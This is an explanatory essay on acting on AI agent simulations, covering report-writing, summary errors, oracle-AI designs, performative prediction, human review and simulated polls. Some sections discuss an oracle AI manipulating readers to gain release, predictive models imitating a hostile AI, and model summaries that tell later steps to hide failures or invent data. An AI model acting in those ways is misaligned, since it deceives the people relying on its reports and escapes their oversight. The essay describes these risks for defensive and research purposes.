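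The shop might decide in advance to raise its price only if the rival follows in at least 70% of runs with every model. If the results for three models are 85%, 80% and 75%, the increase passes the test, although the models could all share the same bias. If they are 90%, 75% and 20%, the average of 62% is not a useful forecast, and running each model another thousand times would only measure the disagreement more precisely. The shop would do better to look up what the rival did the last few times prices changed.

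## Writing the report, and how a report changes what it predicts

If the shop carries out its test plan and the $18 price passes, "The rival will probably follow" is a fair summary for the manager, since the simulated rival did so in 288 of the 360 runs. The rival stayed at $16 in 61 runs and cut its price to $14 in the other 11. A manager who reads only the summary has no reason to prepare for a price war.

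### What a usable report contains

A report that the manager can act on needs little more than a page, as long as the full records are available too.

| Part of the report | What the shop's version might contain |
|---|---|
| Question | If the shop charges $18, will the rival charge at least $17.50 within two weeks? The shop decided beforehand to go ahead only if this happened in at least 70% of runs with every model |
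| What varied | The model, the wording of the rival's goal, the deadline and the rival's stock, in 36 combinations with ten runs each |
| Spread of outcomes | The rival followed in 288 runs, stayed at $16 in 61 and cut its price in 11. In the worst combination it followed in 4 runs out of 10 |
| Validation | The simulated rival reacted like the real one to three of the shop's last four price changes, all of them smaller than $2 |
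| Strongest contrary run | Run 214, in which a rival with too much stock cut its price to $14 on the second day |
| Records | All 360 transcripts, the prompts, the model versions and a list of stalled runs |

The validation entry should state what the simulation was compared with, because readers can't tell from "validated" alone what was tested. For example, a simulated rival that responds accurately to small price changes may still respond wrongly to a large one.

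The strongest contrary run is the one that most weakens the case for the recommendation. It's best to choose it by a rule set in advance, such as the lowest profit for the shop, because otherwise the author may pick a weak objection. The report should also include how often that result occurred, since one dramatic run could be a fluke. If all 11 price cuts happened when the rival had too much stock, the manager can visit the rival's shop and look at the shelves.

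Ordinary code should compute the report's numbers from the records. *Agentsensus* (2026), which simulates story worlds with many agents, describes a good routine for this. An AI assistant wrote scripts that computed every reported figure from the event logs. The researchers read the scripts, checked their output against the records, and corrected the assistant's first analysis where it was wrong.

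### What a model's summary can lose

Few managers will read 360 transcripts, so a language model often drafts the summary. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) compares 28 models and reports a 96.4% score for GPT-5 on faithfulness, which means including only what the conversation supports. Models that reason before answering wrote more complete and concise summaries, but not more faithful ones. Screenplays and customer-service conversations, which resemble simulation transcripts, were among the harder cases. Newer models may do better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, but if about 96% of statements are faithful, a report with 50 statements contains about two that the records don't support.

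Such errors matter most when they change what somebody agreed to or refused. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies the summaries that agents write for themselves during long tasks. In one example, an agent's summary turned a recorded rejection into a requirement to get approval. In a simulated negotiation, the same mistake would make a firm refusal look negotiable.

Two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2% to 2.4% of these summaries and an invented permission in 0.1% to 1.3%. They read only the summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, so the true rates could be higher. If a model summarised each of the shop's 360 runs, a 2% rate would mean about seven such errors. The study also cites an OpenAI report on summaries that contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's training summaries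 and 0.27% of another's, and says that better grading lowered the rate in later training.

A model can also miss a result that is in the records. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) had agents answer 158 questions with a water-chemistry simulator, whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. Changing only how the simulator's report reached the agent lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points. The researchers traced each wrong answer by checking whether the agent had computed the right value, been shown it, and used it. The shop can check a doubtful summary in the same way. If the price cuts are in the logs but not in the text that the summarising model received, a better summarising model won't help.

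Omitted results are harder to catch than invented ones, because every sentence in the summary can still be true. For example, a paragraph that covers only the 288 runs in which the rival followed can mislead the manager. Two easy precautions are to attach a run number to every claim and to ask for a separate summary of the runs that went against the recommendation.

### What officials did with WhatIf

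Readers can also explore the simulation themselves. In WhatIf, the evacuation software that Li and colleagues built for university officials, users can drag coordinators, exits and hazards around a map, or describe a change in words and approve the software's version of it. They can rewind to any moment, start a new branch from there and compare the two versions side by side. They can also click on one of the 12,278 agents to see its persona and why it chose its destination, and then interview it. A report page lists problems, congestion and evacuation progress.

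Five officials each spent 45 minutes planning for a gunman in a stadium. Together they created 14 simulations and made 259 changes, mostly placing people and obstacles or editing announcements. One official added coordinators after reading the report on her first run. Another was frustrated when agents ignored his announcement and kept heading for an exit near a fire, then recognised his own expectations as a source of bias.

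The officials relied more on individual cases than on totals. One compared this to sport, where the score shows who lost but not why. Another interviewed agents who had run towards the gunman and learned that their priority had been to find a friend. The officials also thought such stories would persuade colleagues better than statistics. That persuasiveness is also a risk, because an agent's explanation is itself generated text, and one official complained that the agents' answers were too similar.

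The session logs contain 32 inspections of agents and 3 interviews, and about seven changes for each of these attempts to find out why something had happened. One official said there were so many features that she sometimes forgot she could inspect the agents.

Easy branching also gives useless plans more chances to succeed by luck. The report should therefore include the number of branches people tried, and the operator should rerun the chosen plan several times from the start. Three of the officials later worked together on a shared simulation and had the fewest deaths of any session, but they had already practised on the same scenario, and this was a single run. Li and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't tell whether WhatIf led to better plans than an ordinary discussion would have.

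### An AI that only answers questions

If the boundary holds, the agents can't reach anyone outside, but the principal still reads the report and acts on it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines this problem for a much more powerful system, an "oracle" AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. A superintelligent AI with flawed goals could do enormous damage, and restricting it to answers removes most of its ways to act. But a person who trusts an answer can do things that the oracle can't. An oracle is therefore probably safer than an AI that can act freely, but still needs further precautions.

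Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned the argument into a simple model. They assume the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest reward for escaping, and that at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release it. The oracle then gives that answer, whatever the question. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, because a design that is safe in the worst case should also be safe in milder ones.

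In a milder case, a system with no goal of escaping is rewarded whenever its forecasts come true. It can earn more reward by wording them so that readers make them come true.

### The counterfactual oracle, step by step

Armstrong's solution is to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads.

1. Someone asks about a quantity that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit in three months.
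2. The oracle gives its answer without knowing whether anyone will see it.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure might be 1 in 100.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits three months, compares the answer with the real profit and gives the reward.

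The reward can be written as

R = I · (−(F − o)²)

Here o is the oracle's answer, F is the real profit, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the profit is equally likely to be $4 million or $8 million. After an erasure, an answer of 6 earns an average reward of −4 and an answer of 8 earns −8, so the oracle does best by giving the true average. It gains nothing from a manipulative answer, because the answer can influence people only when the reward is zero.

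Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle forecast 6, it made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts went unread, but its error on published forecasts never disappeared. The design gives the oracle no incentive to manipulate anyone, but the oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its forecast.

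The design has practical limits too. If an oracle is asked whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when the answer has been erased, because otherwise there is no result to score the answer against. The automatic scoring system must also resist manipulation. After an erasure, the operator mustn't put the same question to a second oracle, since the first might predict that people would read the second's answer.

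### When a model predicts another AI's words

Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe a problem that could arise even with a model that only predicts text and has no goals of its own. If someone asks it for a document that people would be very unlikely to write, the best prediction may be that an AI wrote it. They compare this to chess, where a brilliant game was probably played by humans in 1990 but almost certainly by computers in 2022.

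Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to people solving some famous problem within a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance to a hostile AI already existing and publishing a convincing solution to manipulate its readers. A published solution is then ten times as likely to come from the hostile AI as from people, so the model may produce its best guess at what that AI would write. This can happen even if the model itself is neither hostile nor superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher whose advice nobody should trust because they are trying hard to write whatever a malign AI would write.

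There is little direct evidence that text a model attributes to another AI carries that AI's aims. GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI by crediting "an AI writer", but this suggests only that a model can attribute text to an AI. A simulation of trouser buyers poses little of this risk, because people write that sort of thing all the time. The risk is greater in a simulation set in a future full of very capable AI advisers, especially if the principal wants to adopt their plans. One remedy that Hubinger and colleagues discuss is to ask only for what people could plausibly have produced.

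### How far text can move people, and how to limit it

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

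The researchers had told these systems to persuade, and the participants could reply. A written report is less interactive, and its writer usually hasn't been told to persuade, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical effect. A report that comes with a chatbot to answer the manager's questions is more like the experiment.

Length made a large difference. The AI systems averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about 51 words at human writing speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching but was still as persuasive as they were. Short answers therefore reduce the influence but don't remove it.

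Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, goes further by allowing only answers from a fixed list. For the shop, the list could be "follows", "stays" and "cuts". But a manager who sees only one word can't examine the contrary run, which makes the report much less useful. A sensible compromise is to give the decision-maker a fixed form whose figures come from code, and to give the transcripts only to whoever reviews the result.

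Taking a majority vote among several systems can also help. If each of three systems independently gives a distorted answer 5% of the time, at least two will do so in only about 0.7% of cases. If they share the same flaw, the risk stays at 5%. Splitting one answer between systems is less safe. Suppose an operator considers messages of up to 5 bits harmless, which allows 32 possible answers, and has two oracles each supply half of a 10-bit answer. Together they can choose from 1,024 messages, one of which might be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if the operator can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

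The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes removing the motive to manipulate by building a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. This fits an older observation in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) that designers can build question-answering systems without long-term goals. If Bengio's approach works, it would deal with deliberate manipulation, but a forecast can change what happens even when the system that produced it has no goals.

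### Forecasts that change the outcome

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank thinks a customer may not repay a loan, so it charges a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default.

Suppose a simulation predicts what percentage of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money, and the bank publishes the forecast. Some people withdraw anyway, and others do so because they expect a rush:

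withdrawals = 5 + 0.8 × published forecast

A forecast of 5% leads to 9% of depositors withdrawing. If the bank publishes 9% next time, 12.2% withdraw. Each revision brings the forecast closer to 25%, a forecast that would be correct because 5 + 0.8 × 25 = 25.

When the coefficient on the published forecast is negative, a higher forecast lowers the outcome it predicts. For example, if drivers avoid crowded roads, the percentage who use a bridge might be 60 − 0.5 × the published forecast.

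| Round | Depositors: forecast, then result | Drivers: forecast, then result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5%, then 9% | 60%, then 30% |
| 2 | 9%, then 12.2% | 30%, then 45% |
| 3 | 12.2%, then 14.8% | 45%, then 37.5% |
| 4 | 14.8%, then 16.8% | 37.5%, then 41.3% |
| Settles at | 25% | 40% |

If the outcome is a + b × forecast, the forecast that comes true is a / (1 − b). Repeatedly replacing the forecast with the outcome it would produce leads to that value only if b lies between −1 and 1. With b = 1.2, the bank's forecasts would go from 5% to 11% to 18.2% and keep rising until everybody had withdrawn. With b = −1, the traffic forecast would alternate between 60% and 0% for ever.

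Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general version for models that are retrained on new data. Repeated retraining converges on a stable model if a small change in the model changes people's behaviour little enough, and if the measure of error is suitably smooth and bowl-shaped. A later review with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), covers similar results for several forecasters at once and for readers who lose trust after inaccurate predictions.

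*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can settle even when the model's influence is very strong, if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast and training suitably penalizes large predictions. The guarantee covers the direction of the stable part, not its size. For example, if the bank with b = 1.2 always published half of the last result, its forecasts would settle at 6.25% while 12.5% of depositors withdrew.

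Settling down doesn't make an outcome good either. A forecast of 25% is perfectly accurate, but a forecast near zero would have kept withdrawals near 5%. Rewarding accuracy can even encourage exaggeration, as another example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. With one choice of numbers, an event has a 70% chance of happening if the forecaster announces 50%, and a 75% chance if they announce 75%. Announcing 83% raises the chance to 77%. That forecast is too high, but its average squared error is lower than that of the accurate 75% forecast, because the event has become more predictable. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the same incentive might lead more powerful systems to steer the world towards whatever is easiest to predict.

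### When to keep a forecast private

People often want a forecast of harm to prompt action that keeps it from coming true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about AI systems that identify future risks. If a report warns of a jam at a stadium exit, the officials should tell whoever can prevent it. If they then move their coordinators and no jam forms, the forecast was useful even though it didn't come true. Anyone who scores the forecast later needs a record of what the officials did in response.

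Keeping a forecast private is most justified when readers would respond by protecting themselves in ways that hurt everyone else. A depositor who expects a bank run is better off withdrawing early, even if depositors as a group would be better off leaving their money in. The bank can show the forecast to its regulator and use it to arrange enough cash without publishing it. But it shouldn't use privacy to hide that it can't repay depositors, and it may have a legal duty to publish. A leaked forecast may also cause more alarm than a published one.

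Publishing the forecast with a remedy is sometimes better. If the bank can show that it has enough cash for everyone, depositors may react less to the forecast. If that lowers the coefficient from 0.8 to 0.2, the forecast that comes true falls from 25% to 6.25%.

The coefficient is hard to estimate. Agents in a sandbox normally don't see the report, so an ordinary run predicts what happens if nobody publishes it. To estimate the effect of publishing, the operator can add the forecast to the environment as an announcement and repeat the runs with several figures. The result will be rough because simulated people tend to overreact to such changes, and small errors in the coefficient can change the forecast a lot. With a coefficient of 0.7, the bank's forecast settles at about 17%, and with 0.9 it settles at 50%. If the simulation can't distinguish these cases, the bank should prepare for 50%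 before it publishes.

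## Reviewing the result before acting on it

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into the live computers of North America's missile warning system. The display at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD put its interceptors on alert and ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president was supposed to command US forces in a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

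Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memo now public as part of Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell from the display that the attack was false. But within about a minute, officers there and at two other command posts saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. They ruled the warning false in under six minutes, and no nuclear forces went on alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's all-clear at eight minutes.

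*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes the design that makes this check possible. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars track the missile. Some of these sensors send their data straight to the command posts as well as through NORAD's computers, so officers can compare NORAD's picture with data that a fault in those computers can't alter.

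Nobody established exactly what went wrong. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault. The remedy was to run tests at a separate $16 million facility instead of on the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

Another false alarm followed in June 1980. NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending messages formatted like real attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip changed some zeros to twos, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD then changed the format of the test messages, and the bomber command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data in most cases before alerting the crews. Likewise, an agent simulation's output should look different from a record of real events,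 and someone should compare it with data from another source before acting on it.

### Four ways to connect a result to an action

A simulated result can serve only as advice, or it can lead to an action that needs someone's approval, goes ahead unless someone vetoes it, or happens automatically. A principal can choose a different option for each kind of action. For example, the clothes shop might let software change a price by 20 cents but require a manager's approval for a $2 increase.

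Treating the result as advice suits decisions that are rare, expensive or hard to undo, because the principal can weigh it against what the simulation left out. The university officials did this when they adopted two evacuation proposals and sent the third for further study. But people can ignore good advice, since nothing obliges them to respond to it. They can also follow advice so regularly that the software is in effect making the decisions. Recording how often the principal departs from the advice would reveal both problems.

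Requiring approval means that nothing happens by default and one named person is responsible. The main difficulty is volume. A manager who spends 20 seconds on each of 200 price changes a day needs more than an hour, yet 20 seconds is only long enough to see whether a number looks normal. The manager would notice a price of $180, but not a forecast that omits customers who leave without buying.

A veto lets reviewers concentrate on unusual cases, and work continues when they are away. However, when a reviewer doesn't object, nobody can tell whether they were satisfied or absent. The bomber crews worked under a similar rule in June 1980, when they prepared to take off first and stood down once the warning proved false. They could easily shut off their engines, but the Soviet Union might have noticed them starting. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked whether an American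 alert could set off a Soviet one, and an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good. A veto is therefore safest when nobody outside will react before the time for objections runs out.

Automatic action makes sense when waiting would do more harm than the occasional error. It also suits the sealed sale of an invention, where asking a person to approve the deal would mean revealing the secret first. But software can repeat a single mistake very quickly, for instance by mispricing thousands of products before anyone looks. A limit on total losses helps, as does a rule that stops the software when real sales differ too much from the forecast. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, designed to launch a nuclear strike if the country's leaders were out of contact, appears to have left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

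### Agents that rehearse a step and then take it

Some AI agents run the simulation and carry out the action themselves. WebDreamer, an agent that Yu Gu and colleagues built in 2024, uses a language model to predict what a web page would look like after each possible click. It scores the predicted results, makes the most promising click on the real site, and repeats the process. This avoids trying out actions that can't be undone, such as confirming a purchase. On a set of web tasks, simulating clicks first raised the success rate from about 18% to about 24%. Today's agents are much more capable, but they still depend on how accurate their predictions are.

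Prediction accuracy varies a lot, as the Qwen Team's tests of imitated software showed, and even small error rates compound over a long plan. If each prediction independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 predictions in a plan are right is only 36%.

Searching for the best action adds another risk, because an agent that keeps searching until an action passes its own test is likely to find one that passes by mistake. If its model has a 5% chance of wrongly rating each harmful action as safe, and the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten harmful actions looks safe.

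After each real step, ordinary software should compare the result with the prediction and stop the agent if they differ in a way that matters. This check comes too late for a step that does permanent damage, so any such step should need approval from outside the agent, however well the rehearsal went.

### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing a result before acting on it is worthwhile if

chance of error × loss × share of errors caught > cost of review and delay

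Suppose a company plans an investment based on a simulation that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost 2 million pounds. A review that catches 60% of errors saves 0.1 × 2 million × 0.6 = 120,000 pounds on average. If the review and the delay cost 20,000 pounds, the company gains a net 100,000 pounds on average.

The same calculation shows when to stop reviewing. After the first review, the chance of an undetected error is 4%. A second review that catches 60% of the remaining errors would save 48,000 pounds, which still justifies its cost, but a third would save only 19,200. This assumes that each reviewer can find errors the others missed. If they all read the same summary and it leaves out the worst runs, the later reviews will add very little.

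Reviewers can also reject sound plans. If the company would earn 500,000 pounds from a sound plan and its reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 500,000 = 22,500 pounds. This reduces the gain from the first review to 77,500 pounds.

Companies rarely know what share of errors their reviewers catch, but they can measure it. For example, they can put a known error into each of ten old reports, mix these with unaltered ones, and count how many of the errors a reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds six, the true share could be from about 26% to 88%. Even at 26%, the review would be worth 52,000 pounds, so a rough measurement is enough in this example.

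### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

People tend to accept a machine's answer even when they could have found the right one themselves. Researchers call this automation bias, and it can greatly reduce the share of errors that a review catches.

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got 20% right and the most experienced 46%, so experience offers only partial protection. Business forecasts differ from breast scans, but if the company's reviewer caught only 20% of errors, the review would be worth 40,000 pounds instead of 120,000.

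Even people trained to use AI may miss its errors. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received only correct advice scored 85% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%.

Some methods reduce the bias. Linda Skitka and colleagues showed in 2000 that people made fewer such errors when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before relying on the AI, for example by having them decide before seeing its answer, reduced overreliance more than explaining the answer did. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so a manager shouldn't choose a review procedure by how much the reviewers like it.

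Extra work can also lead reviewers to accept more errors. In a 2025 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI. Those who had to correct the errors they reported accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was easier. A reviewer who must write a page to reject a result but only has to click to accept it has the same incentive to agree.

### Making a review more than a rubber stamp

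Critics of human review argue that it becomes a rubber stamp, which gives the organisation someone to blame but little protection. The experiments partly support them, and telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to change much. It is more useful to change what reviewers know, what they have to write and how much depends on their decision.

The officers in 1979 did well largely because they had independent data. The shop's reviewer could get such data from the rival's past price changes and the stock on its shelves, but not from a second language model. The reviewer should also write down an expected result before opening the report, so that they question any surprising figure.

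Reviewers should record their reasons whether they accept or reject a result. The reasons should show the next reader what the decision depends on, as in "The rival followed three of our last four increases, but none was as large as $2", rather than "Looks reasonable". Reviewers may start copying old reasons into new forms, so the organisation should still test them with planted errors.

A small, reversible trial depends least on the reviewer's attention. The shop's two-week trial in one branch would show what customers do there even if everyone believed a bad forecast. It also limits the possible loss. If a mistake would cost 20,000 pounds instead of 2 million, the review is worth only 1,200 pounds by the earlier calculation, and a quick check may be enough. Nobody can test a bank run or a bomb threat on a small scale, so decisions about them need stronger independent evidence.

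Past success can make an organisation overconfident. Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible mistake. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan objects that the same false alarms could have been much more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. In 1979 the command posts held 78 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, as well as 1,544 routine ones, so the staff had plenty of practice at recognising false alarms. But Senators Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of bad data. Planted tests should therefore include both correct and incorrect alarming results.

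### Simulated people reported as real ones

In March 2026, Axios reported an Aaru simulation as evidence of what people think about doctors and nurses. The simulation came from a campaign for better maternal health, and Heartland Forward is the think tank behind it. Its *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) gave results to a tenth of a percentage point, with 52.6% trusting physicians and 52.1% trusting nurses. The think tank explained only in a note at the end that Aaru simulates people, and it also claimed there that the method avoids bias.

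The "poll" reported experiences as well as opinions. It stated that nearly 60% of respondents reported complications in pregnancy or childbirth, either their own or those of someone close to them. The respondents were simulated, so they had no such experiences to report. Heartland Forward's press release, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), called them "Americans". Such a figure is not a sound basis for planning hospital services, because hospital records and surveys of real patients can measure complications directly.

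Axios added the editor's note to its interview with the campaign's founder, *Olivia Walton* (2026). A local story on 31 March, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026), said 88% of Americans consider maternal mortality a serious issue and didn't mention the simulation. A note at the end of the original document was evidently not enough to ensure that stories citing the numbers also said they were simulated.

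In July the campaign commissioned a survey of 1,001 real voters. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 77% said maternal health needs to improve, and that 13 of 15 policy proposals had at least 80% support. The survey used different questions, so it can't confirm the 88% figure, but it suggests that the simulation was right about broad public support. Readers of the first stories still had no way to know that no real people had been surveyed at that point.

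The poll-tracking site 50+1 (2026) responded by refusing to include simulated respondents in its averages, even when a pollster mixes them with real ones. It argues that a poll has to ask people what they think, and it cites a second AI-generated "poll" from the Public Sentiment Institute that appeared that month.

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended in June, now states that "poll" and "survey" should not describe data created by AI. Researchers who use simulated answers must identify them as simulated and explain how they produced them. AAPOR can expect this of researchers, but it has no power over a think tank's press office.

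A simple check can stop bad figures from spreading, as a hoax in August showed. Median Strategies, an unknown company, published invented polls, including one that put Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead. Bass's campaign shared it, and within fifteen minutes the price of a bet on her victory rose from about 63 to 65 cents on one prediction market, as Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) report in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*. There is no sign that the company used AI. The New York Times and 50+1 left the polls out of their databases because basic information was missing and the company didn't answer their questions, though 50+1's head of research admits that a company with plausible answers might have fooled her. AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication and advised journalists to ask about methods. For a simulated poll, the most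 useful question is how many real people answered.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should be aware of.

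These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, credit, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to make sure that the people overseeing them are competent. The amendment kept this duty (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

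Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

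A result can fall under Article 22 even if it is called "advice". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automatic score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank that questioned a customer's digital twin and nearly always followed the result could face the same argument, even if an employee signed every letter.

Neither article covers most of the simulations a principal is likely to use as advice. The shop uses its forecast to set a price for everyone, not to make a decision about one identifiable person, and retail pricing is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The articles probably don't cover a university that uses simulated crowds to help plan an evacuation either. The principal may still be responsible for the outcome under other laws, such as those on workplace safety or negligence. But these two articles could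 protect one applicant for a small loan and yet require no review of the simulation behind a plan that affects 13,000 people in a stadium.
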